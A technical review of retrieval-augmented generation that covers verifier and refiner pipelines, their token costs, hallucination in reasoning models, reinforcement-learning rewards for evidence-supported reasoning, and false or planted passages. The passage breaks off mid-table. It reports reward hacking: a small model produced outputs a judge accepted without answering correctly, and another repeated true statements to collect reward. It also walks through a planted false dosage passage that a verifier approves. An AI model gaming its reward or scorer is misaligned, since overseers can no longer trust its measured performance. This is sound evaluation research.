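The experiment is too small to establish that the verifier and refiner reduce errors, but it doesn't show that they are useless either. Wrong answers fell from about twelve to about six when they were used, and a real reduction of that size would matter in drug safety.

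### An uneven comparison

Some of the reported accuracy scores can't be simple percentages of questions answered correctly. With 200 questions, each is worth half a point, so a single run could produce 96.5% or 97%, but not 96.85%. Similarly, each of the 1,000 PubMedQA questions is worth a tenth of a point, but the reported score is 88.49%. The researchers may have averaged several runs or dropped answers that GPT-4 could not grade. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and no one else can check the AEQA scores because the dataset is private.

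The grading may also have favoured the pipeline. GPT-4 gave each answer a grade from 1 to 5 as well as a verdict, and Muneeswaran and colleagues designed this grader to assess both the rationale and the answer. Plain RAG produces no rationale. The top grade also requires extra relevant facts from the context, which a short correct answer lacks. On AEQA, the average grade fell from 3.54 without retrieval to 3.28 with plain RAG, although accuracy rose by ten points, so the grade depends on more than correctness. It is unclear how far these criteria influenced the verdicts, because the researchers did not compare GPT-4's judgements with those of people.

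The comparison also gave Factual Evidence more computation, with up to four model calls per question against one for plain RAG. A fairer baseline would have used as much computation, for example by answering several times and taking the most common answer, or by reasoning at length over the passages in a single call. The 13-point gain from writing a rationale and answer together suggests that a slightly better prompt for plain RAG would have closed much of the gap.

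Later results also suggest that the advantage depends on the set-up. When Khan and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for a rationale, its accuracy on PubMedQA rose by three points. Their model, retrieval and scoring all differed from those of the 2023 experiment, so this gain is not directly comparable with the 16-point gain found there, but it does show that not every system improves that much.

### Counting the calls and the tokens

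When the verifier rejects a statement, the system makes four calls and processes the context three times. Otherwise, it makes three calls and processes the context twice. Every call except the last takes the context as input, and every call after the first takes the rationale. The refiner also takes the verifier's comments.

Let C, R, V and A be the lengths in tokens of the context, the rationale, the verifier's comments and the answer. If the corrected rationale is as long as the draft, the full sequence uses 3C + 3R + V input tokens and 2R + V + A output tokens, while plain RAG uses C input tokens and A output tokens. These counts leave out the question and the instructions, which are usually short.

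The average context for the drug questions was 1,846 tokens. The other lengths are not known, so the table assumes 300 tokens for the rationale, 400 for the verifier's comments and 150 for the answer:

| Version | Model calls | Readings of the context | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 1 | 1 | 1,846 | 150 |
| Rationale and answer in one call | 1 | 1 | 1,846 | 450 |
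| Rationale, then answer | 2 | 1 | 2,146 | 450 |
| Full system, nothing rejected | 3 | 2 | 4,292 | 850 |
| Full system, something rejected | 4 | 3 | 6,838 | 1,150 |

Under these assumptions, the full sequence uses up to 3.7 times as many input tokens as plain RAG and up to 7.7 times as many output tokens. Writing the rationale in a separate call adds only 16% to the input, but verification and refinement then double or triple the input.

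The refiner would run fairly often. If a rationale has five statements and the verifier has a 10% chance of rejecting each one, rightly or wrongly, it would reject at least one statement in 41% of rationales.

If the verifier and refiner really add 3.1 points, they produce one more correct answer for every 33 questions. At the four-call rate, that answer requires about 150,000 extra input tokens and 23,000 extra output tokens. A company that monitors drug safety might find this worth paying for. For a customer-service system, the delay could matter more than the price, because each call has to wait for the one before it.

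Shortening the context to triples means checking takes fewer tokens, but keeping whole paragraphs and skipping the check may be better. With triples averaging 285 tokens and the other lengths unchanged, the full four-call sequence would take in about 2,155 tokens, almost the same as writing a rationale from whole paragraphs and answering without a check. In the ablation, the unchecked version with paragraphs was more accurate, at 93.8% against 91.3% for the checked version with triples.

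### Fixed steps, or steps the model chooses

Factual Evidence follows the same steps for every question. In agentic RAG, by contrast, the model decides whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a fixed pipeline. Neither system writes or checks a rationale, so the results concern how to organise extra steps in general.

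The fixed pipeline first decides whether a question needs a search. It then has a model write a hypothetical answer to use as the search query, and a small reranking model sorts the results. The agent can search or answer, and in these tests it took at most three turns. The table shows the results for questions about personal finance, with four sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Good answers, fixed pipeline (%) | Good answers, agent (%) | Input tokens, fixed pipeline | Input tokens, agent | Seconds, fixed pipeline | Seconds, agent |
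|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 | 58.4 | 1,743 | 4,978 | 8.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 87.3 | 1,743 | 4,834 | 35.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 91.0 | 1,743 | 4,943 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.8 | 1,743 | 4,766 | 62.6 | 93.8 |

The agent did better only with the smallest model. With models of 4 billion parameters or more, the fixed pipeline was about three or four points ahead, and the agent used almost three times as many input tokens. With 648 questions, the margin of error on these differences is about three points, so the fixed pipeline's lead is modest, but the agent's extra tokens clearly did not improve its results with these models.

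An answer counted as "good" if an LLM judge, Selene-70B, considered it correct and complete without seeing a reference answer. The fixed pipeline's prompt also allowed the model to use general knowledge, so the scores do not show whether the documents supported the answers. Ferrazzi and colleagues did not measure the answer quality of plain RAG, so it is unknown how much either system improves on it.

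The retrieval tests did include plain RAG. They used NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when the relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On the finance questions and posts from an English-grammar forum, plain RAG averaged 45.5, the fixed pipeline 49.5 and the agent 43.9. The agent may not have recognised when it needed more evidence, since it searched again in only about 10% of cases. When it did, an average of 53% of the documents it retrieved were the same as before.

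The agent was better at wording queries. When the researchers tested this step alone on four sets of questions, its retrieval score was 55.6, compared with 52.8 for the pipeline's automatic rewriting and 50.3 for plain RAG. But the agent was also free not to search, and on FEVER, the fact-checking test, it searched for only 49% of the claims that called for it, compared with 84% for the fixed pipeline.

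Ferrazzi and colleagues also timed the parts of the fixed pipeline. Retrieval took at most 5% of the total time and reranking at most 2%. Nearly all the rest went to two language-model calls, one to rewrite the query and one to write the answer. Factual Evidence's extra steps are also language-model calls, so they would probably account for most of its response time.

### When the model already reasons before it answers

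Reasoning models may already have much of the benefit that GPT-3.5 got from writing a rationale. In line with this, Liu and colleagues found that asking recent models to show their reasoning gave no consistent gain. Whether checking the rationale still helps depends on how closely these models follow the retrieved text as they reason.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this for small reasoning models. Each question came with a passage containing the evidence, so a failed search could not explain the errors. They used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the passage supported each sentence of the reasoning. They also removed steps from the reasoning to identify the key sentences, those most relevant to the answer. The table shows results on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1,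 a much larger reasoning model.

| Result on NewsQA (%) | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the passage supports | 67.4 | 92.0 |
| Reasoning with no unsupported sentence | 6.0 | 28.4 |
| Reasoning with no unsupported key sentence | 39.1 | 52.9 |
| Unsupported sentences when the answer is correct | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| Unsupported sentences when the answer is wrong | 40.6 | 19.7 |

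Even for Qwen3-1.7B, the passage supported 92% of answers but fully supported the reasoning in only 28% of cases. Length explains part of the gap. If one sentence in ten is unsupported and the errors are independent, a chain of twelve sentences is error-free only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Some of the rejected sentences are also harmless transitions, but even when only key sentences are counted, almost half of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning still contained an error.

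Unsupported sentences were about twice as common when the answer was wrong, so a verifier that finds them would have some value as a warning. It would also add a lot of computation. If a pipeline used this reasoning as its rationale, the verifier would reject something in at least 70% of cases, and the refiner would have to run in each of them.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether an unsupported step does harm when the final answer is right. For such cases, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported statements. R1-Distill-1.5B gave unsupported answers to 59% of the new questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are inflated because the researchers generated five candidate questions per case, asked each five times and kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, the result shows that many of the mistakes were real misreadings of the passage that could affect another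 question.

Model size makes a large difference. Over five sets of questions, the passages supported 66% of R1-Distill-1.5B's answers, 20 points less than for the version with 7 billion parameters. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, raised the share of supported answers by only 0.2 to 1.4 points across three small models. Factual Evidence's verifier and refiner, which also relied on the model that wrote the rationale, similarly contributed little.

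All these support scores come from LLM judges, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that more human evaluation would make the scores more reliable. They did not run the same models with reasoning switched off, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning itself affected how well the answers were supported.

*HalluWorld* (2026) includes that comparison for two much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its questions have known answers because they refer to a defined model world. Some can be answered by reading the supplied context carefully, and others are about what would follow from events in it.

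| Hallucination rate (%) | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, facts in the context | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6, facts in the context | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, causes and consequences | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Opus 4.6, causes and consequences | 20.1 | 25.2 |

Reasoning more than halved reading errors but increased inference errors. The researchers hypothesize that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events. If they are right, a verifier for a reasoning model should focus on inferences.

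A similar trade-off appears when models answer trivia questions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without their thinking mode and found that thinking corrected some wrong answers but overturned some right ones. The experiment tested whether answers were factually accurate, not whether a given text supported them. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but researchers disagree about the cause. In one study it covers, training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either alone tended to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on examples.

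Rankings of leading models offer a broader but less controlled comparison. In November 2025 Vectara, which sells tools for retrieval and hallucination detection, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and used its own detector to check each summary against the article. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries, the lowest rate. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason at length.

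These differences may not come from reasoning, since the models also differ in size, training and writing style. The prompt told them not to infer anything, which penalises a model for drawing a sound conclusion that the article does not state. The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which began as work at Vectara, proposes a different method, in which an LLM judge is given examples of hallucinations that people marked in other models' responses to the same article. With these examples, its verdicts were notably closer to human ones than those of existing automatic methods. The paper, too, describes hallucination in RAG as frequent, even with leading models.

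Reasoning models also differ greatly in how well they stick to a source. On the document test by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Grok 4 54.7% and o3 36.2%, with margins of error of about two points. All four models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone does not ensure that a model sticks to its source.

These rankings cover models from 2025, and the *HalluWorld* results date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. The evidence for checking a strong reasoning model is therefore indirect. CheckRLM raised a reasoning model's average score well above plain RAG's, but it also ran new searches as it went. Researchers would have to give the same reasoning model the same passages and number of tokens to isolate the value of the 2023 sequence today, and compare one long attempt at an answer with a rationale that a verifier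 and refiner have checked.

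## Training models to write supported rationales

Checking every rationale at run time can triple the text a system processes per question. Developers can instead check rationales during training, so that the model learns to write supported ones and later produces both the rationale and the answer in one call. They usually do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for each training question, a rule or an LLM judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

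In CRAFT, Liu and colleagues used a judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge lengthened training by 23%, from 9.6 to 11.7 hours, and the trained model writes only about 145 tokens per question. Nothing checks those tokens, so any unsupported statement the model still makes reaches the user.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The pharmacist asks for the Tarvexin limit for a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 25. One output derives the limit of 20 mg from the two relevant passages. Another also answers 20 mg, but relies on memory rather than the passages to classify a rate of 25 as severe kidney disease. Both receive 1, so training makes every token in both more likely, including the unsupported step. An output that reasons correctly but gets the final number wrong receives 0, so training discourages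 its good reasoning too. This reward also encourages guessing, because a guess might be correct, while "I don't know" always receives 0.

Nie and colleagues measured how training on correct answers alone affects small reasoning models. It barely changed Qwen3-1.7B's average F1 over five question sets (69.3 before, 69.9 after), but the share of its answers that the passage supported fell from 90% to 82%. For R1-Distill-1.5B on NewsQA, the final answers became better supported during training, while the reasoning became less well supported. Pham and colleagues had also found that support fell slightly in two of their three models after such training.

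### Four rewards in CRAFT

Each CRAFT output has four fields: a plan that splits the question into sub-questions, a list of chosen documents, the reasoning, and the answer. The reasoning may cite only the chosen documents. Four rewards, each between 0 and 1, cover these fields:

- Format: 1 if every field is present and in order, otherwise 0.
- Documents: 1 if the chosen documents are exactly those the dataset marks as necessary, 0.5 if the two lists overlap, and 0 if they do not.
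- Answer: 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, otherwise 0.
- Judge: the share of four yes-or-no checks that the output passes. An LLM judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the chosen documents, whether the answer follows from it, and whether the cited documents support its claims.

An output with the wrong format also gets 0 for documents and answer, but keeps its judge score. The total R is the plain sum of the four. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each output with the others for the same question:

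R̂ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive R̂ makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. CRAFT uses groups of eight, but four invented outputs for the Tarvexin question are enough to show the effect:

| Output | Format | Documents | Judge | Answer | R | R̂, all four rewards | R̂, answer reward only |
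|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 20 mg from both passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | +1.22 | +1 |
| Answers 20 mg, but classes the patient's rate from memory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 3.25 | +0.56 | +1 |
| Misclasses the patient's rate and answers 40 mg | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Derives 20 mg, but leaves out a closing tag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.44 | −1 |

The mean is 2.625 and the standard deviation is 1.125, so the best output gets (4 − 2.625) / 1.125 = 1.22. It would score no higher than the output that relies on memory if only the answer reward were used, but with all four rewards it gets about twice as much. The output that relies on memory still has a positive score, so training still reinforces its unsupported step, though less strongly.

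### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 questions. They report exact match and faithfulness, which here means the share of outputs that the judge accepts overall as consistent and supported by the documents. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Exact match / faithfulness (%) | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
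| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without the judge reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with all four rewards | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

The untrained model had answered the question about Aaron Spelling correctly after identifying him as English. The trained model identified him as American and cited the American figure.

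The judge reward contributed little to these gains. Across four output formats and three question sets, it added 1.5 to 2.3 points of faithfulness and 1.6 to 2.0 points of exact match. In the format above, the documents reward already penalises reasoning from the wrong passages, which leaves less for the judge to correct.

A shorter format, with only reasoning and an answer, gives a cleaner test because, without the judge, the only rewards are for format and a correct answer. Training on those two rewards raised faithfulness from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and lowered it by less than a point on HotpotQA. So rewarding correct answers does not always make reasoning less supported, although it did in Nie and colleagues' small models. This may be because, when many of the documents are distractors, finding the right answer usually requires using the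 right documents. Adding the judge reward improved both measures by a further 1.5 to 2.0 points on every dataset.

The high faithfulness scores did not carry over to new material. On questions about news articles the model had not trained on, faithfulness rose from 19.0% to 48.7%, so the judge still rejected more than half the outputs. Exact match rose from 56.6% to 63.5%.

The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an exact match of at most 1.4% on any dataset when it used the full format. With two shorter formats, its exact match was zero, yet the judge accepted 84–92% of its outputs. The same model scored 24–37% when it had to give only an answer, so it could answer some questions but had learned to produce outputs that the judge accepted without answering correctly. The 3-billion-parameter model had the opposite problem with a format that left out the document list. It answered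 32% of MuSiQue questions correctly, but the judge accepted fewer than 1% of its outputs. Most of its outputs also had the wrong format.

### When the same judge trains and scores

Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied both the judge reward during training and the faithfulness scores afterwards. If it consistently misses certain errors, the model being trained could learn to exploit this, and that model's faithfulness score would rise without any real improvement.

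The 93% agreement between this judge and human labels was measured on 500 MuSiQue outputs from the trained 7-billion-parameter model, to which two annotators applied the same four checks. Cohen's kappa was 0.78. Agreement looks high partly because most outputs passed. When checking whether the documents supported the claims, the annotators rejected 108 outputs, and the judge accepted 25 (23%) of those. It also rejected 17 that the annotators accepted. Because these errors nearly cancel out, the judge's overall pass rate (80.0%) was close to the human rate (78.4%).

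The annotators did not label outputs from the untrained model, so the check cannot show whether the judge is more lenient towards the style it had rewarded. It also covers only one of the three question sets, and it tests the four individual checks, whereas the faithfulness scores come from a separate overall verdict. A bias of a few points could explain the roughly two points that the judge reward added to faithfulness, but not the 25-point gain on MuSiQue. The similar gain in exact match is better evidence that the judge reward helped, because exact match does not depend on the judge.

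A reward can also do without a judge. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a model according to how much the evidence raises the probability of its response y:

log P(y | question, evidence) − log P(y | question, no evidence)

If the Tarvexin leaflet raises the probability of a response from 0.1 to 0.8, the difference in log probability is log 8, or about 2.1. If the probability without the leaflet was already 0.7, the difference is only about 0.1. The reward therefore favours responses that depend on the evidence. But a response can depend on a passage and still misread it, so the reward doesn't replace checking what the passage says.

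### Rewarding support in a search agent

In CRAFT, the documents are fixed before the model starts. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a model that searches as it reasons. Their method, VERITAS, builds on Search-R1, an agent that learns from correct answers alone. It adds up to two small rewards:

R = 1.0 · (exact match) + 0.05 · (reasoning uses the retrieved text) + 0.02 · (answer appears in the last reasoning)

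Calling a large model for every training step would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples. They used most of these to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to imitate Claude's judgements about the use of retrieved text.

The version rewarded only for exact match and for using retrieved text worked best. Average exact match over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the score for using retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. Zhou and colleagues describe this 8.9-point gain as about 14%, which is the relative increase. Three further training runs gave exact match between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain in accuracy is small but fairly stable.

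The gain in support has the same weakness as CRAFT's, because the small model that supplied the reward also scored the results. One researcher labelled 100 examples and agreed with the model on 91. But those examples came from Search-R1, before the new training, so they cannot show whether the trained agent learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

In the experiments, adding a reward for correct formatting to Search-R1 left its accuracy about the same but lowered its score for using retrieved text from 60.8% to 36.3%. The version with this reward often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

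### Scoring each step

CRAFT gives each output a single total score, so it can still reward an unsupported step when the answer is correct. Two methods from February 2026, both called FaithRL, address this by scoring individual sentences.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to compare each sentence with the evidence needed to answer the question. If an output scores above its group's average, training reinforces only the supported sentences, and if it scores below, training penalises only the unsupported ones. In the Tarvexin example, the step recalled from memory would get no credit, even though the answer was right.

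They also reward the model for declining when the documents lack the answer. Let x₀ and y₀ be the shares of questions that the untrained model gets right and wrong. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns y₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs x₀. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong. With those rates, the expected reward for answering with a probability p of being right is

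0.163p − 0.592(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 0.78, so on a question that the documents can answer, the model does better by refusing unless it is at least 78% likely to be right.

The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while training on correct answers alone brought no meaningful improvement. The effect on accuracy depends on which questions count. In half of the test questions a necessary document was missing, and the correct response was to refuse:

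| Average over three question sets (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, answer reward | Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL | Qwen2.5-7B, answer reward | Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all questions | 80.7 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Correct answers, answerable questions | 80.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 70.7 |
| Wrong answers, answerable questions | 13.3 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 8.7 |
| Correct refusals, unanswerable questions | 81.1 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |

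Both models answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly. The largest drop was Qwen's on MuSiQue, from 65.9% to 54.2%. Qwen refused 37% of the answerable questions in that dataset, up from 11%, but when it answered, it was right 86% of the time, up from 74%.

The refusal reward and the sentence-level check each lowered Qwen's accuracy on answerable questions when Gui and colleagues added them separately to ordinary answer training. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 68.6% with the refusal reward alone and to 71.3% with the check alone. With both, it was 70.7%.

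Nie and colleagues' method gives every token −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning gets 1 if HHEM-2.1, a small hallucination detector, classifies it as supported by the passage, and −1 otherwise. There is no reward for refusing. When the detector flags an unsupported sentence during training, the model also generates a new continuation from the last supported sentence. Both versions are identical up to that point, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows it.

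The model soon found a loophole: it could collect rewards by repeating true statements. Asked which of two films had the older director, it restated who had directed each film again and again but never compared the directors' birth dates. Nie and colleagues added penalties for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones and for repeated phrases. The results, averaged over five question sets, were:

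| Supported answers (%) / F1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| Answer reward only | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| Sentence-level method | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The gain for R1-Distill-1.5B over the answer reward is misleadingly large, because training with that reward lowered the model's accuracy. The sentence-level method beat the best of the other methods tested by 8.1, 1.2 and 3.8 points of F1.

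The reasoning also improved. In correct answers to NewsQA questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for R1-Distill-1.5B and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B, not the detector used in training, judged the sentences, so these results are less circular than the scores for CRAFT and VERITAS.

The result depended heavily on the detector. When Qwen3-8B replaced HHEM-2.1 as the detector, Qwen3-1.7B reached an F1 of only 67.4, lower than before training, and the share of supported answers fell to 83.4%. An unreliable detector can make both accuracy and support worse.

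The methods also need different data. CRAFT's full format needs a list of the necessary documents for every training question, and Gui and colleagues' method needs the evidence itself. Nie and colleagues' method needs only a passage and a correct answer, which a company could more easily collect from its own records.

### Does rewarding support cost accuracy?

The cost depends partly on how much weight support gets. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) varied this weight for a model that answers medical questions:

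| Weight of the support reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 74.6 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| Evidence score | 58.7 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

The evidence score rose by 24 points as the weight increased to 0.5, with no loss of accuracy. Above 0.5, support improved only slightly and the model began to hedge. Accuracy varied by about a point at most, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

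VERITAS rewards only answer correctness during the first pass through the training data, then gradually adds a reward for using retrieved text. When Zhou and colleagues applied that second reward from the start, the support score rose from 69.7% to 76.6%, but exact match fell from 44.7% to 43.3%. They suggest that rewarding support early stops the model from exploring different ways to reason. The version with the early reward was still no less accurate than Search-R1, which had no reward for support.

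A modest reward for support, alongside an equal or larger reward for correct answers, therefore need not reduce accuracy and can raise it by a point or two. The clearest drops in accuracy came from a poor detector and from Gui and colleagues' method, which made models refuse questions they could have answered. In drug safety, some of those refusals may be worth accepting if they mean fewer wrong doses. All the models trained with CRAFT, VERITAS and the two FaithRL methods had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether much larger models, which already make fewer such errors, would benefit as much.

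## When the retrieved text is wrong, incomplete or planted

A verifier compares the rationale with the retrieved passages, so it approves an accurate restatement of a false passage. Training has the same limit when its rewards depend on how well the reasoning matches the text in the prompt. A false passage can come from an outdated document, a copying mistake or someone who wants to change the answer.

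### One false passage, from retrieval to answer

Suppose a website copies the Tarvexin leaflet but gives the limit in severe kidney disease as 80 mg instead of 20 mg, and the pharmacist's collection includes that copy. In Factual Evidence, the error could pass through every step:

1. Retrieval. The false passage covers the drug, the dose and severe kidney disease, so its vector lies close to the question's. The retriever returns it and misses the true leaflet.
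2. Rationale. The model writes "The limit in severe kidney disease is 80 mg" and cites the passage.
3. Verification. The passage contains exactly that figure, so the verifier labels the statement CORRECT-EXPLICIT.
4. Refinement. The verifier has rejected nothing, so the system skips this step.
5. Answer. The model answers 80 mg, four times the true limit, with a citation that supports it.

The check can even introduce the error. If the model writes the true limit of 20 mg from its training but cites the false passage, the verifier rejects the statement because it contradicts that passage. The refiner then changes 20 mg to 80 mg.

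Retrieving the true leaflet as well solves only part of the problem. The rationale then contains one statement for each passage, and each matches its source, so a verifier that checks statements separately can approve both. The answerer, which does not receive the passages, must choose between 20 mg and 80 mg with no indication of which figure came from the manufacturer.

### How often models follow false text

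Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, took 2,250 questions and claims from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER. They paired each with its original context and with a version that Gemini-2.5-Flash had altered. The alterations were of four kinds, in equal numbers. The same model then answered under several prompts:

| Accuracy with altered contexts (%) | Swapped names | Contradictions | Changed dates | Distracting evidence | Average |
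|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Plain RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflection on the evidence | 69.5 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Instruction to override false context | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Context-Driven Decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

With the original contexts, plain RAG scored 84.9%. On average, step-by-step reasoning made no detectable difference and reflection helped a little, given a margin of error of about two points. On three Claude models, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. An explicit instruction to override the context when it conflicts with established facts helped much more than step-by-step reasoning or reflection.

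In Context-Driven Decomposition, the model states the answer the context implies and the answer it would give itself. If they differ, it identifies the premise that causes the conflict and decides which answer to keep. This was the best method on altered contexts, but it scored only 67.2% on the original ones, almost 18 points below plain RAG. If a share p of contexts is false, it beats plain RAG only when

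78.1p + 67.2(1 − p) > 63.0p + 84.9(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 54%. Few organisations would keep a collection that bad, so the method makes sense only for questions where something already suggests a conflict.

These scores do not measure how often the model followed the false text. The altered contexts evidently still held useful information, since plain RAG did better with them than with no context. In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the only context. Plain RAG answered 15.0% correctly and Context-Driven Decomposition 62.0%. With plain RAG, the model adopted the misconception in at most 85% of its answers, since the answers not marked correct may include refusals and hedges. The researchers did not ask these questions without context.

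In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Llama-3-8B answered 81.6% of health questions correctly from memory, 93.9% with a helpful document and 0.4% with the most misleading kind of document. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a drop from 91.5% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, even though the prompt told the model to put the correct answer first and treat the context with scepticism. Reasoning models may be less easily misled. In *IRB* (2026), a factuality benchmark, they made fewer errors than other models when retrieval went wrong.

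Training can also teach a model to ignore false passages. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of passages, one true and one fictitious, and trained it to answer using only the true one. Accuracy on about 165 test questions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 77.0% to 98.2%. But the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the model may have learned to recognise how that dataset's fictitious passages are written. Every prompt also contained a true passage, which the pharmacist cannot count on.

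### Asking for more text, or declining to answer

When the passages are true but incomplete, the verifier can search for more. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong et al., 2025) adds this step to a system for medical questions. An 8-billion-parameter verifier selects the relevant passages from the first ten and judges whether they are enough. If not, it writes a query for the missing evidence, for up to three rounds in total. Qwen2.5-7B then answers from the selected passages, and the verifier checks the draft for unsupported claims. In the Tarvexin example, the verifier could detect that no passage covers kidney disease and search for that limit.

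The researchers entered the system in a competition with 500 medical questions. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B without the verification loop and with M1-32B, a much larger medical model. Recall here measures how much of the reference answer a response covers. The table gives the 75th percentile, the score that the best quarter of responses reached or exceeded.

| Score (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | VeReaFine | M1-32B |
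|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, short answers | 16.8 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Recall, explaining why an answer is wrong | 35.8 | 55.9 | 53.9 |
| Recall, multi-hop questions | 23.6 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| Recall, checking a multi-hop chain | 38.7 | 47.5 | 38.7 |
| Reasoning steps identified in such chains | 50.8 | 75.1 | 82.6 |

VeReaFine clearly improved on the smaller model, but the competition allowed only three entries, and none was plain RAG with the same documents. The gains could therefore come from ordinary retrieval, the extra searches or the final check. Phasook and colleagues argue that further rounds cannot make answers less factual, but they assume that the verifier's corrections never do net harm. That assumption can fail when a draft is already good, because the harm from false alarms can then outweigh the benefit of correcting real errors.

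Searching again is no use if the collection lacks the fact. A system should then decline to answer, and Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, built a verifier to decide when. A small model scores how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a candidate answer. A classifier then combines the scores and labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. Combining them matters for multi-hop questions, because one passage can look convincing while another necessary one is missing. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and the score

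s = P(supported) − βu

reaches a chosen threshold. Here u measures uncertainty, including disagreement between passages, and β sets how much it counts.

A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. It should also lower risk, the share of those answers that the passages do not adequately support. The researchers built 4,026 test examples from HotpotQA by removing evidence or changing the answer:

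| Risk (%) when the system answers | 30% of questions | 50% of questions | 70% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 31.8 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
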